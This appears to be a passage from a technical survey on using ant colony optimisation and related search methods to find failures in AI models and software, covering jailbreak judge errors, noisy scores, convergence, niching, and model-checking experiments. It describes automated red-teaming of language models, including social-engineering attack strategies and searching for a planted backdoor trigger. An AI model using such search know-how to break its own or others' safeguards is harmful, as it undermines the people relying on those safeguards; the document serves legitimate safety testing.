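Luck can come from randomness in the model's answers or from scoring errors. Testers often use a second model, called a judge, to decide whether an answer is harmful. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares judges with human majority votes on 596 answers. About one in six answers that a specially trained classifier flagged as harmful was harmless. Three general chat models acting as judges caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers.

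In a search for rare failures, false alarms can outnumber real ones. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 produces a harmful answer, and the judge catches all of these but also flags 1% of harmless answers. Out of 10,000 prompts, it flags 10 real failures and about 100 harmless answers. These false alarms mislead any method that relies on the judge. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correcting for false alarms.

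Picking the highest score makes the measurement error larger. If 10,000 harmless prompts all have a true score of 0.3 and the measurements vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest measured score will be about 0.68. A prompt with a true score of 0.5 would usually score lower than that.

An ant colony then builds more prompts like the lucky one. Suppose ants choose one of 20 strategies in each of five turns, each strategy starts with a 5% chance of being chosen, and the colony moves 20% of the pheromone to its best plan in every round. After one false alarm, each strategy in that plan has a 24% chance, and the chance that the next ant repeats the whole plan rises from one in 3.2 million to one in 1,256. If the false alarm remains the best result, 15% of ants repeat the plan after five rounds and 58% after ten.

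Pheromone can also reduce the effect of noise if it changes slowly, because lucky and unlucky scores then largely cancel out. *Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments* (2018) cites a proof that an ant colony's runtime grows only linearly with the variance of the noise, in settings where the (1+1) EA often fails. *The Benefit of Sex in Noisy Evolutionary Search* (2015) shows that keeping more solutions isn't enough to prevent such failures, because with enough noise, a population that changes only by mutation cannot solve even OneMax efficiently, although it re-measures every score.

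These proofs provide little assurance for prompts built from tokens. Scores can cancel out only if ants use the same value many times, but in a table of 2 million values, most of the tokens they try appear only once.

The colony must also be able to revise an old score. *Runtime Analyses of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms in the Presence of Noise* (2023) mentions a Max-Min Ant System that kept its best-so-far solution without measuring it again. It could solve some noisy shortest-path problems, but it could not solve others in less than exponential time, if at all. *From Understanding Genetic Drift to a Smart-Restart Mechanism for Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* (2022) avoids this problem by drawing new noise each time an algorithm reads a score, so that one exceptional result cannot skew the rest of the run.

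*Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) repeats each attack on a language model several times, with a new random seed each time, and uses the average success. With ten repeats, 10,000 queries cover only 1,000 prompts, and a failure that occurs in 10% of runs still has a 35% chance of staying hidden. Repeating only the flagged prompts, before the ants deposit any pheromone, takes fewer queries. In the example with 110 flagged answers, ten repeats each would take 1,100 queries. Repeats don't help if the judge misreads the same wording every time, and the tester then needs a different judge or a person to read the answers.

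### Smaller vocabularies

The simplest remedy for an empty pheromone table is to give the ants fewer options. They can choose strategies instead of tokens. A strategy might be to pose as a colleague, claim that a request is urgent or add to a cover story. A language model then turns each strategy into a message. Twenty strategies over five turns give 3.2 million possible plans but only 100 pheromone values.

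Another remedy is a candidate list, which limits each step to a few promising options. *HeatACO* (Lin, Mei and Zhang, 2026) uses a list of 20 candidates for each city in a travelling salesman problem. Tran and colleagues use 32, which reduces the table for 100,000 cities from 10 billion values to 3.2 million.

| Options for the ants | Possible inputs | Values, one per option and step | Values for all pairs of steps | Average uses of each value in 10,000 queries |
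|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens at 20 positions | 10^100 | 2 million | 1.9 trillion | 0.1 for options, one in a million for pairs |
| 32 tokens at 20 positions | 10^30 | 640 | 194,560 | 313 for options, 10 for pairs |
| 20 strategies in 5 turns | 3.2 million | 100 | 4,000 | 500 for options, 25 for pairs |

With 20 strategies, even a table of all pairs is used often enough to be informative, so a smaller vocabulary helps with interactions as well as with empty tables. It also makes noise more likely to average out, although the language model that writes the messages adds some of its own because it can phrase the same plan differently each time.

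The search can only find inputs that can be built from the options it is given. Candidate lists work well for routes because good tours mostly connect nearby cities. Text has no comparable measure of which tokens are close to a failure. If a language model proposes the 32 most likely tokens at each position, the prompts will read naturally. But the lists will probably leave out a planted phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", the backdoor trigger in Khilar's example, in which case the search cannot find it with any number of ants.

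Strategy lists have the same weakness. *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) lets a coding agent rewrite the attack strategy itself, and the paper's comparisons suggest that this works better than choosing from a fixed library. A tester who uses ants could add new strategies between rounds, but each new one starts with no history in the table.

### Local search

Local search can greatly improve the routes that ants find. Lin and colleagues tested the plain Max-Min Ant System on problems with 500 cities, and its tours were on average 6.14% longer than the optimum. Adding a local search, which replaced two legs of a tour whenever this made the tour shorter, reduced the gap to 0.16%. With 10,000 cities, it reduced the gap from 38.32% to 1.19%.

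In testing, however, each small change takes a new query. A prompt of 20 tokens has 2 million neighbours that differ in one token. A five-turn plan has 95, so testing every neighbour is practical for a few promising plans but not after every walk. Any black-box method that uses local search needs just as many queries.

### Neural networks that guide the ants

Neural networks can supply information about choices that no ant has tried. *DeepACO* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trains a network that takes a problem and predicts the heuristic guidance η for every choice. During training, the pheromone stays at 1 while ants build solutions to many random problems, and the network learns to favour choices that lead to better solutions. In a new search, its predictions stay fixed and the pheromone changes as usual. After minutes of training, the network's guidance beat expert-designed guidance on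 eight types of problem, including routing, scheduling and packing.

In *Ant Colony Sampling with GFlowNets for Combinatorial Optimization*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) were concerned that such training concentrates on one kind of solution. They use a GFlowNet, a network that learns to produce solutions with a probability proportional to their reward, so that several good regions keep a reasonable chance of being sampled. On travelling salesman problems with 500 cities, using the same numbers of ants and rounds for each method, the gap to the optimum was 5.04% for plain ants, 1.77% for DeepACO and 1.56% for their own system, GFACS. But on real vehicle-routing problems with 100 to 299 locations, plain ants did best, with a gap of 2.50%, compared with 2.69% for GFACS and 3.27% for DeepACO.

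Lin and colleagues achieved 0.16% with plain ants and local search, far better than either neural result. But their colony made 160,000 walks per problem (32 ants over 5,000 rounds), while Kim and colleagues allowed 1,000 (100 ants over 10 rounds), not counting local search in either case. A tester would need at least one query per walk, so the comparison doesn't show that learned guidance would be useless with few queries.

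Lin and colleagues also added predictions from existing networks to their own colony. Without local search, the best predictions cut the gap for 500 cities from 6.14% to 0.81%. But with local search and 10,000 cities, all three sets of predictions widened the gap, from 1.19% to between 1.29% and 1.75%. Testers can rarely run much local search, so the first result is closer to their situation.

Wrong guidance could be a serious problem in testing, because a network trained on known failures may rate unfamiliar ones low. Lin and colleagues limit the predictions' influence so that pheromone can later override them. *NeuFACO* (2025), another system for the travelling salesman problem, uses trail limits to keep its network from dominating the search too early.

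Tran and colleagues' DyNACO goes further by updating the guidance during the search. Every few rounds, its network receives the current pheromone and the best solution so far, then adjusts the probability of each choice. The network learned to give negative guidance to almost all choices that had reached the pheromone ceiling, which pushes the ants towards alternatives. For 100,000 cities, adding the network reduced the gap from 3.12% to 1.90% and the search time from 223 seconds to 172. The same mechanism might stop the colony from settling on a false alarm caused by a lucky score, but Tran and colleagues did not test this.

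*RefineEvo* (2026) uses an automated search to find a function that computes η and leaves the pheromone rule unchanged. In all of these methods, η is still a number attached to a single choice or to a step from one choice to the next. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that compressing everything the network has learned into one table of these numbers may limit their method. Better numbers can improve the ants' choice of which tokens to try first, but the table still can't represent an interaction between distant tokens.

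The experiments with DeepACO, GFACS, HeatACO and DyNACO cover routing, scheduling and packing problems, not the search for failures in software or AI systems. Training would also be much harder for that search. Tran and colleagues trained on 320 random problems, where scoring any solution takes very little computation. To train a comparable network, a tester would need many AI systems with known failures, or many queries to earlier versions of the same system.

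The closest equivalent is the failure predictor that Uesato and colleagues built for their humanoid agent. It greatly shortened the search without pheromone, so learned guidance may be enough by itself. But Ye and colleagues found that, on optimisation problems, ants that updated their pheromone reached better solutions than ants that only sampled from the learned guidance. It is still unknown whether pheromone would help a search that already has a good failure predictor.

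## Does the search cover many failure regions or settle on one?

Pheromone and learned guidance both send ants back to choices that have already scored well. This helps a colony reach its first failure, but it can also lead to convergence in solution, where ants keep rebuilding the same scenario. A tester usually wants to know about other failures too. Suppose a colony finds a failure after 1,000 of its 10,000 queries, and 95% of later ants rebuild the same scenario. Only 450 of the remaining 9,000 queries then go elsewhere. If one random query in 1,000 hits a second failure region, 9,000 random queries would almost certainly find it, but 450 would have only a 36% chance.

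### The double-bridge experiment

Real ants also settle on one option when two are equally good. *The self-organizing exploratory pattern of the argentine ant* (Deneubourg, Aron and Goss, 1990) describes an experiment that later inspired ACO, in which two bridges of equal length connected an ant nest to a food source. The ants used both bridges at first, but after some time nearly all took the same one. Over repeated trials, they settled on each bridge about half the time.

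Dorigo and Stützle give the formula that researchers fitted to such experiments. If m₁ ants have crossed the first bridge and m₂ the second, the next ant takes the first with probability

p₁ = (m₁ + k)^h / ((m₁ + k)^h + (m₂ + k)^h)

The constant k sets how many crossings it takes before a difference in traffic affects the ants' choice of bridge, and h sets how strongly they favour the busier one. Simulations matched the real ants well with k at about 20 and h at about 2.

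Suppose seven of the first ten ants take the first bridge. A split at least this uneven, in either direction, occurs in about a third of trials even if each ant is equally likely to take either bridge. The eleventh ant then takes the first bridge with probability 27²/(27² + 23²), or 58%. The table shows what happens if later ants divide exactly as the formula predicts.

| Ants so far | Crossings of each bridge (h = 2) | Next ant takes the first bridge (h = 2) | Same probability if h = 1 |
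|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 and 3 | 58% | 54% |
| 100 | 65 and 35 | 71% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 887 and 113 | 98% | 54% |

With h = 2, a lead of four ants decides the outcome, whichever bridge has it. With h = 1, the early lead persists but does not grow.

The formula describes the colony as a whole, and single ants may follow a milder rule. For *Individual rules for trail pattern formation in Argentine ants (Linepithema humile)* (2012), Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues filmed ants in an empty arena and estimated the pheromone around them. The ants turned in proportion to the difference between the pheromone on their left and right, divided by the sum of the two. This rule resembles h = 1, yet when the researchers simulated ants following it on a double bridge, about 70% ended up on one branch. They attribute this to ants correcting their course many times on the way to the fork, so that a slight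 bias at each step adds up to a strong preference.

### Two equally bad failures

In most ant colony algorithms, the pheromone exponent α, which corresponds to h, is 1. A colony can still settle on one failure because pheromone evaporates. Recent random choices therefore always influence the colony more than older ones.

Suppose one choice leads to failure region A or B, and both score 1. An ant chooses A with probability p. In each round, one ant deposits pheromone, which shifts a share ρ of the total to the region it chose. So p rises by ρ(1 − p) with probability p and otherwise falls by ρp, which leaves it unchanged on average. But the chance that two ants choose different regions, 2p(1 − p), shrinks on average by a factor of 1 − ρ² per round. It halves about every 17 rounds at ρ = 0.2 and about every 1,700 at ρ = 0.02. If ten ants deposit equal amounts in each round, it halves about every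 170 rounds at ρ = 0.2.

The search settles on one region faster with a best-so-far update that replaces the best scenario only when another scores higher. Once an ant has found A, no scenario in B can beat it, so B receives no more deposits. The probability of choosing B then falls from 50% to 5% in ten rounds at ρ = 0.2. With a pheromone floor, ants still choose B, but only occasionally.

The colony can be more likely to settle on the larger failure region. If A contains nine times as many scenarios as B and ants start by choosing at random, they find A first in about 90% of runs. Random testing would also usually find A first, so the colony tends to settle on the same failure.

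### Traces that repel

Pheromone can also mark places to avoid. In *Distributed Covering by Ant-Robots Using Evaporating Traces*, Wagner, Lindenbaum and Bruckstein (1999) designed rules for robots that clean a building without a map. The robots leave traces that fade with time, and they prefer the path with the weakest trace because it has gone unused the longest. Places have no scores because the aim is to visit all of them.

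The building is a graph with n nodes, at most Δ links per node and diameter d, which is the greatest distance between any two nodes, counted in links along the shortest path. Under the rule ANT-WALK-1, robots mark links separately in each direction. ANT-WALK-2 adds a little memory so that a robot can search depth-first, going forward until it finds nothing new and then retracing its steps. Under VERTEX-ANT-WALK, robots mark nodes instead of links.

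An earlier report by Wagner, Lindenbaum and Bruckstein (1996), *Cooperative Covering by Ant-Robots using Evaporating Traces*, contains the proofs. The bounds depend on the number of robots k and on a sensing error ε, which is zero if robots read traces perfectly. The first bound also depends on the graph's "cut-resistance" r, which is n − 1 for a single corridor and much smaller for a well-connected building.

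Wagner, Lindenbaum and Bruckstein (2000), in *ANTS*, describe a better node rule, under which a single ant needs at most nd steps. Every node starts with the mark 0. An ant at node u finds the neighbour v with the lowest mark, taking the one marked longest ago in a tie. It sets u's mark to v's mark plus 1, then moves to v.

While any node is still unvisited, no node's mark can exceed its distance to the nearest unvisited node. So no mark exceeds d, and the marks add up to at most nd. After t steps the marks add up to at least t, so an ant that has taken more than nd steps must have visited every node. On a graph without loops, 2n steps are enough.

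A tester could apply these rules to the email agent by treating each of its 10^10 scenarios as a node and linking scenarios that differ in one step. Then n is 10^10, Δ is 90 and d is 10. Each move takes a query.

| Rule | What it covers | Upper bound on time | Email agent, one ant, no sensing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANT-WALK-1 | All links | nΔ(r + (1 + ε)n/k) | 9 × 10^21 |
| ANT-WALK-2 | All links | nΔ · ⌈(1 + ε)/k⌉ | 9 × 10^11 |
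| VERTEX-ANT-WALK | All nodes | nΔ^d/k | 3 × 10^29 |
| Node rule from 2000 | All nodes | nd, for one ant | 10^11 |

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up, so without sensing error the second bound doesn't improve with more robots. The 1996 report gives this bound with nΔ/2 instead of nΔ, but that appears to be a mistake, because a graph can have nΔ/2 links and depth-first search crosses each of them twice.

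Even the best of these bounds is too large to be useful for the email agent. At one query a second, 10^11 queries take about 3,200 years, and listing the scenarios in order would take a tenth as long. The bound is polynomial in the number of nodes, but that number grows tenfold with each step added to the scenario. Visiting 10^10 nodes takes at least about 10^10 moves under any rule, so better traces cannot make it practical to visit them all.

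The tester could instead cover the small construction graph, where each node is one event at one step. Ten scenarios can cover all 100 events, since each scenario uses ten, but they would almost certainly miss a failure that needs ten particular events together.

Repelling traces are more useful if the tested system has a manageable number of states. If a tester sorts the states of an agent's simulated office into 200 groups, each at most 12 moves from any other, the node rule visits them all within 2,400 moves. However, the proof assumes that the ant can return along every link, and an agent cannot undelete a file unless the tester restores a saved state. The bound still holds if some links sometimes fail, provided that reliable links form a network that reaches every node and d is the diameter of that network.

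Small changes to the marking rule can remove the guarantee. *Derandomizing Random Walks in Undirected Graphs Using Locally Fair Exploration Strategies* (Cooper, Ilcinkas and colleagues, 2011) studies ants that keep one mark per link for both directions. Always taking the link unused for longest can then take exponential time, while always taking the least-used link takes at most a constant times d times the number of links. Choosing by visits to nodes is riskier. *Lower Bounds for Graph Exploration Using Local Policies* shows that always moving to the least-visited neighbour, or to the one unvisited for longest, can take superpolynomial or even exponential time. The node rule from 2000 avoids this because its marks are not visit counts.

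### Attraction and repulsion together

A colony can also use both attractive and repellent traces. In *On the Convergence of Ant Colony Optimization with Stench Pheromone*, Cong, De Schutter and Babuška (2013) analyse a traffic-routing algorithm in which ordinary pheromone attracts ants to the best road and "stench" pheromone drives them away when too many converge on it. They prove that the pheromone update eventually reaches a stable mode in a two-arc network, and present this as a first step towards a general proof. A two-arc network can represent the double bridge, but not a test scenario with many successive choices.

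A tester could add stench to every choice in a confirmed failure, but this can hide other failures that share some of those choices. If all options for the email agent start with equal pheromone, and the tester cuts the pheromone on the ten choices in a known failure to a tenth of its starting level, a second failing scenario that shares five of those choices becomes about 39,000 times less likely. It would be safer to let the ants choose freely and lower the deposit for any finished scenario that closely resembles the known failure.

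### Niches, colonies and restarts

Niching methods maintain several groups of solutions in one search. In fitness sharing, each solution's score is divided by the number of similar solutions, including itself. If ten ants reach a region that scores 1.0 and one ant reaches a region that scores 0.8, each of the ten gets 0.1 and the other gets 0.8. Ants in both regions get the same score when there are five in the first for every four in the second. Crowding lets a new solution replace only a similar one, and clearing gives credit only to the best solutions in each neighbourhood.

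Even with niching, a single table with one value per option and step cannot store both AA and BB, the failures in the earlier two-step example. Several colonies with separate tables can store one failure each, but they could all settle on AA unless the tester reduces the reward for scenarios that another colony has already found. Splitting the search among five colonies also leaves each with only a fifth of the queries.

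*Apply Ant Colony Algorithm to Search All Extreme Points of Function* (Pang, Liu and colleagues, 2009) keeps ants apart by location. The program divides the function's input range into cells, puts one ant in each and lets it move only to a neighbouring cell with a lower value. The ants gather around different low points, and the program then divides the occupied cells more finely. The search took 0.7 seconds for a function of one variable, starting with 20 cells. For a function of two variables, starting with 1,600 cells, it found 36 extreme points but took 3,203 seconds. The braking test, with five settings and 30 values each, would start with 24.3 million cells, each needing at least one query.

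Restarts are simpler. The tester clears the pheromone table and runs the colony again, which may give a different result. If the colony settles on each of two regions half the time, five runs have only a 6% chance of all ending in the same one. Restarts work poorly for a masked failure. If the colony settles on its region in only 5% of runs, the tester needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of finding it at least once. Blocking the known failure before restarting is much more efficient in that case, as it was with KataGo's early passing.

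### Species of prompts

*Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) applies niching to red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its failures. In its evolutionary search, a language model produces variants of earlier prompts, and an automatic toxicity classifier scores the tested model's answers.

The program sorts prompts into species, each led by its highest-scoring member. The distance between two prompts is a weighted average of how much they differ in meaning (70%) and how differently the classifier rates their answers (30%). Prompts unlike any existing leader go into a reserve pool, where new species can form. If the distance between two leaders falls below 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, their species merge. A species holds at most 25 prompts, so a successful one cannot crowd out the rest. A species that has supplied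 parents for new prompts but made no progress for seven generations stays in the archive and uses no more queries.

In five runs with species, the search reached a peak toxicity of about 0.73, compared with 0.47 in five runs without them. Keeping the search diverse did not lower its best score, although five runs is a small number. Shelar and Desell also sorted the prompts into topics and computed the effective number of topics, exp(H), where H = −Σ p_t ln p_t and p_t is the share of prompts on topic t. Four equally common topics give a value of 4, while four topics with shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give about 1.2. Both this number and the plain count of topics were higher with species.

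Each run ended with 12 to 28 species. On average, leaders of different species were 1.93 times as far apart as prompts within a species. This is weak evidence that the species represent different failures, because the program forms species by distance and merges those that are too close. The topic counts are more independent, but that comparison used different parts of the two versions' populations.

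### An archive of weaknesses

Niching belongs to a wider family of methods called quality-diversity search, which looks for solutions that are both good and different from one another. A common version, MAP-Elites, divides possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best solution found in each. A new failure is compared only with others in its cell, so a severe crash cannot displace a milder failure of another kind.

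*AICHILLES*, by Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), uses such an archive to test programs that AI agents have rewritten to perform better. It looks for valid inputs on which the new program does worse than the human-written original, by crashing, taking much longer, using much more memory or giving a worse solution. A separate language-model agent searches for each of these four types of failure. The archive groups inputs into cells by how often each line of the program runs, and each cell keeps the input with the largest performance gap between the two programs.

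Zhou and colleagues found 49 distinct weaknesses in 30 rewritten programs. Of these, 25 concerned running time, 11 memory, 7 crashes or invalid results, and 6 solution quality. They compared their method with random inputs, two other standard testing methods and a single language-model agent. Each method had six hours and five runs with different random seeds. The simpler methods sometimes found a crash, but often kept producing similar crashes and missed the other types. None of them found a distinct weakness in solution quality.

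More time would probably not have helped the simpler methods much. On three of the five applications, AICHILLES reached its final count within 20 to 30 minutes. Its advantage came partly from using line counts to judge how different two inputs were. Inputs with very different settings can run the same faulty code, and similar inputs can take different branches. Zhou and colleagues compared three measures of diversity, and line counts led to more distinct weaknesses than either the distance between inputs or a record of which paths had run.

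The comparison did not include an ant colony. A colony could use a similar archive by depositing pheromone for the best scenario in each cell, preferably in a separate table per cell. But counts of executed lines are of little use for a language model, because the same code runs whatever the model answers. For an agent, the tester could instead use the sequence of tools the agent calls.

### How many failures are there?

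The number of distinct failures depends on how they are grouped. Suppose a braking controller crashes when an obstacle is 26, 27, 28, 31, 32 or 40 metres away, with all other settings the same. These six crashes can count as anywhere from one to six distinct failures.

| Grouping rule | Distinct failures |
|---|---|
| Every failing input counts separately | 6 |
| A crash joins a group if it is within 1 metre of any member | 3 |
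| A crash joins a group if it is within 3 metres of any member | 2 |
| A crash joins a group if it is within 3 metres of the group's first member, starting from 26 | 3 |
| All collisions count as one failure | 1 |

The fourth rule's groups also depend on the order in which the search finds the crashes. If the search found the crash at 28 metres first, the rule would group the one at 31 with it but not the one at 32.

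Zhou and colleagues try to group failing inputs by cause. They count two inputs as the same weakness if both cause the same type of failure and the same function in the program dominates both runs. This rule can count one mistake as two weaknesses. For example, one rewritten program decides how many copies of each part of a large AI model to run. The original program assigns one copy at a time and recalculates the load after each, whereas the new one assigns up to 20 from a single list. With 8 parts and 288 copies, the list is too short and the program crashes. On other inputs the program finishes, but the copies are badly balanced because the loads in the list are out of date. The same shortcut therefore counts as two weaknesses, one for the crash and one for the poor quality. The rule also counts two unrelated mistakes in one function as a single weakness if both only make the program slow.

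A tester can check the grouping of a learned model's failures by repairing one failure and rerunning the others. Failures that disappear together probably have a common cause. The number of groups found this way can differ from the number found by judging appearance. For example, KataGo's cyclic failures look similar, but training did not remove them all together.

A comparison between search methods is fair only if the tester fixes the grouping rule beforehand and gives every method the same number of queries. The rule should also differ from the signals that guide the searches. AICHILLES searches for new patterns of line counts, and Zhou and colleagues use the same counts to identify the function behind each weakness, which may favour their method. Reporting the number of groups found under two or three rules would show whether the ranking of the methods depends on the rule. Recording how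 many independent runs reached each group also helps, because groups reached only once suggest that others remain.

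## What have ant colonies found in software and control systems?

Researchers have used ant colonies to search for failures mostly in concurrent programs, which run several processes at the same time, and in simulated control systems, such as a car's automatic transmission. The ants often found failures that exhaustive search or random sampling missed. It is less clear how much the pheromone contributed to this success.

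### One bad state in a huge graph

A program's state consists of the values of its variables and the point each process has reached. Model checking treats every possible state as a node in a graph and every step between states as an edge. Some states violate a requirement, for example because no process can continue. A path from the starting state to such a state is called an error trail. It shows programmers how the failure happens, and shorter trails are easier to understand.

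The graph usually grows exponentially with the number of processes. A standard example is Edsger Dijkstra's dining philosophers, who sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. Each needs two forks to eat. If everyone picks up one fork and waits for the other, nobody can ever eat, and the program is deadlocked. The experiments in *ACOhg* (Alba and Chicano, 2007) use a version in which n philosophers have 3^n states, only one of which is a deadlock, and the shortest error trail has n + 1 states. With 20 philosophers, the search has to find one state among 3.5 billion, at the end of a trail of at least 21 states.

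This deadlock is rare and fairly deep, but the number of active philosophers can guide a search towards it. A philosopher waiting for a neighbour's fork cannot move, so this number falls gradually as the deadlock approaches.

Model checkers traditionally search the graph systematically. Breadth-first search visits every state one step from the start, then every state two steps away, and so on. It finds the shortest trail but has to store a huge number of states. Depth-first search follows one path as far as it can before turning back. Best-first search continues from the state that is closest to an error according to the guidance.

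### Short walks in stages

An ordinary ant colony cannot search a graph of this size. A table with one pheromone value for each pair of states would need about 1.2 × 10^19 entries, or 91 billion gigabytes of memory. An ant that walked until it found the error could also take a very long time.

Alba and Chicano's version, ACOhg (short for "ACO for huge graphs"), stores pheromone in a hash table, which has entries only for edges that ants have used. It also stops every walk after a fixed number of states, λ. Most walks then end without an error, so the program needs a way to score unfinished ones. It adds a penalty to the length l of the walk, and lower totals are better:

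penalty = p_p + p_c · (λ − l)/(λ − 1)

The constant p_p applies to every walk that misses the error. The second term applies to walks that end early because all the next states are already on the ant's path. Without this term, an ant that ran into a loop would score well because its walk was short. Alba and Chicano set both constants to 1,000. With λ = 10, a full-length walk that misses the error scores 1,010, and one that gets stuck after four states scores about 1,671.

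Walks of ten states cannot reach a deadlock at the end of a 21-state trail. The program could raise λ during the search, but the experiments used what Alba and Chicano call the missionary technique. The colony runs in stages of a few rounds each, and the program stores the best walks from each stage. The ants start the next stage from the states where those walks ended, and the program discards the old pheromone to save memory. This technique only moves forward, unlike the n-ANT algorithm, which starts ants everywhere and learns a path backwards from the target.

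### Twenty philosophers

In the main experiment, five ants walked in each of ten rounds, and a new stage began every two rounds. A run therefore made at most 50 walks and visited at most 500 states. The guidance for each state was 1 / (1 + number of active processes).

| Method | Runs that found the deadlock | States in the error trail | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACOhg | 64 of 100 | 36 on average | 8.5 MB | 0.27 s |
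| Best-first search | 1 of 1 | 101 | 15.4 MB | 0.06 s |
| Depth-first search | 0 of 1 | – | over 512 MB | – |
| Breadth-first search | 0 of 1 | – | over 512 MB | – |

The systematic methods give the same result every time, so one run of each is enough. The ants could find one state in 3.5 billion within 500 visits, but the guidance had made the problem fairly easy. Best-first search used the same guidance and found the deadlock in less time, with no risk of missing it. The ants' advantages were a much shorter trail and lower memory use. A tester could also run the ant search three times, which at a 64% hit rate gives a 95% chance of finding the deadlock at least once.

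Alba and Chicano then varied the length of the walks and the number of rounds per stage, with 100 runs for each of 50 combinations. The share of runs that found the deadlock ranged from 0% to 100%. The 16 combinations that never found it could produce trails of at most 20 states across all stages, and the shortest trail to the deadlock has 21. A limit on the length of a test for an AI agent could likewise be too short to reach a failure. Alba and Chicano also chose the settings for their main experiment through a systematic trial on the dining philosophers, so a new program might need different ones.

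### Discarding the pheromone

In one experiment, Alba and Chicano ran the search with walks of 25 states and either kept the pheromone from one stage to the next or discarded it. Comparing the two helps show whether pheromone matters.

| Rounds per stage | Hits with pheromone kept | Hits with pheromone discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| 2 to 6 | 500 of 500 | 499 of 500 |
| 7 | 99 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
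| 8 | 99 of 100 | 97 of 100 |
| 9 | 93 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| 10 | 50 of 100 | 56 of 100 |

With one to nine rounds per stage, the ants found the deadlock in 891 of 900 runs whether or not the program kept the pheromone. With ten rounds per stage, there is only one stage, so there is no pheromone to discard. The difference there between 50 and 56 hits is therefore due to chance, which gives an idea of how much these numbers vary.

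With one-round stages, if the program discards the pheromone between stages, each deposit disappears before any ant can follow it. Pheromone can then influence the ants only through a local update, similar to that in Ant Colony System, which discourages them from repeating each other's choices. All 100 runs still found the deadlock, so guidance and staged restarts were apparently enough on this problem. The 50 combinations in the earlier experiment also support this. The program always discarded pheromone between stages there, and one-round stages had the highest hit rate, or tied for it, at every walk length.

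The scoring rule may explain why deposits mattered so little. As Alba and Chicano describe it, every full-length walk that misses the deadlock gets the same score, whether it ends with two philosophers stuck or 18. Deposits could therefore discourage loops, but only the guidance could favour walks that came closer to the deadlock.

This also limits what we can conclude from the experiment about ant colonies in general, because pheromone might be more useful with a more informative score. Most of the hit rates were so close to 100% that pheromone could hardly improve them. In stages of two or more rounds, the ants could still follow deposits from earlier in the same stage. A full ablation, which removes one component and leaves everything else unchanged, would have switched off the ants' response to pheromone entirely. Keeping the pheromone did shorten the trails slightly in some cases, for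 example from 29.9 to 27.0 states with five rounds per stage.

### Five other models

In their other 2007 paper, Alba and Chicano tested ACOhg on models of five faulty programs, with and without guidance. Each run had up to 100 rounds of ten ants, and each walk's score included the guidance value of its last state.

| Model | What it represents | Hits without guidance | Hits with guidance | Average trail with guidance | Best-first trail |
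|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| giop22 | Messages between two clients and two servers | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 44 | 44 |
| marriers4 | Matching four suitors with partners | 57 of 100 | 84 of 100 | 87 | 108 |
| needham | A security protocol with an intruder | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 6 | 10 |
| phi16 | 16 dining philosophers | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 23 | 81 |
| pots | A telephone service | 49 of 100 | 99 of 100 | 5 | 7 |

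Guidance raised the hit rate on both models where there was room for improvement. Best-first search found all five errors and was faster than the ants each time, but the ants examined fewer states on three models, for example 110 instead of 695 on the telephone service. Examining fewer states could matter more for an AI agent, where each step may require a call to a large model.

Without guidance, half of the runs on the telephone service missed the error, which is surprising because the shortest trail to it has only five states and the runs could make up to 1,000 walks. A plausible reason is that only the first 20 walks began at the starting state. After that, the missionary technique moved the ants further into the graph, and they may have moved past the error. A tester could reduce this risk by sending a few ants from the starting state in every stage.

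Alba and Chicano also compared their guided ants with published results for a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates earlier solutions. With 17 philosophers, the genetic algorithm found the deadlock in 52% of runs and took 197 seconds, while the ants always found it and took 0.28 seconds. On the security protocol, the genetic algorithm succeeded in 3% of runs and took 3,068 seconds, while the ants always succeeded and took 0.23 seconds.

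The comparison is less clear than these numbers make it look, because the genetic algorithm ran on an older computer, tested programs in a different language and used a different checking tool. Alba and Chicano reasonably argue that the hardware cannot explain the gap, since their processor's clock was only four times as fast, but that still leaves the differences in language and tool. Best-first search also solved the security protocol in 0.02 seconds and the case with 16 philosophers in 0.04 seconds, so beating this genetic algorithm is weak evidence that pheromone helps.

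### Larger programs and other methods

Some programs must eventually do something, such as send a lift after someone calls it. A program violates this kind of requirement if it can loop forever without doing it. In *Ant Colony Optimization for Testing Concurrent Systems*, Chicano and Alba (2008) extended ACOhg to find these failures by having the ants look first for a suspicious state and then for a path from that state back to itself. They tested four models that can be made larger by adding processes. The ants found errors in models too large for the standard depth-first method, and their memory use grew very slowly. In most cases, the error trails lengthened in proportion to the size of the model. These results show that ants can search large graphs, but they were compared with an exhaustive method that uses no guidance.

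*Ant Colony Optimization Based Model Checking Extended by Smell-like Pheromone* (Kumazawa, Yokoyama and colleagues, 2016) added a "smell" that spreads backwards from the error, much as the smell of food attracts real ants from a distance. On average over three models, this made the search 23% faster and halved the length of the error trails. It did not improve results on the largest model, which had 266,218 states. More importantly, the program has to know where the error is before it can spread the smell, so the method can help explain a known failure by shortening its trail but cannot help find an unknown one.

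A comparison with random search would be more informative. In *Comparing metaheuristic algorithms for error detection in Java programs*, Chicano, Ferreira and Alba (2011) tested an ant colony, simulated annealing, particle swarm optimisation and two genetic algorithms on 17 concurrent Java programs. According to Kumazawa and colleagues, the comparison also included random search. Each search could examine up to 200,000 states, and the randomised methods were run 100 times on each program.

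Chicano and colleagues concluded that these methods as a group found errors more effectively than the classical ones, but did not single out the ant colony or conclude that it beat random search. They also reported that hit rates tended to be higher when a method spread its search evenly over shallow and deep states. This fits the results for ACOhg, where moving the starting points forward mattered more than keeping the pheromone.

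### Scoring a control system over time

Testers of control systems usually write the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about when events happen, and use the requirement's robustness as the failure score.

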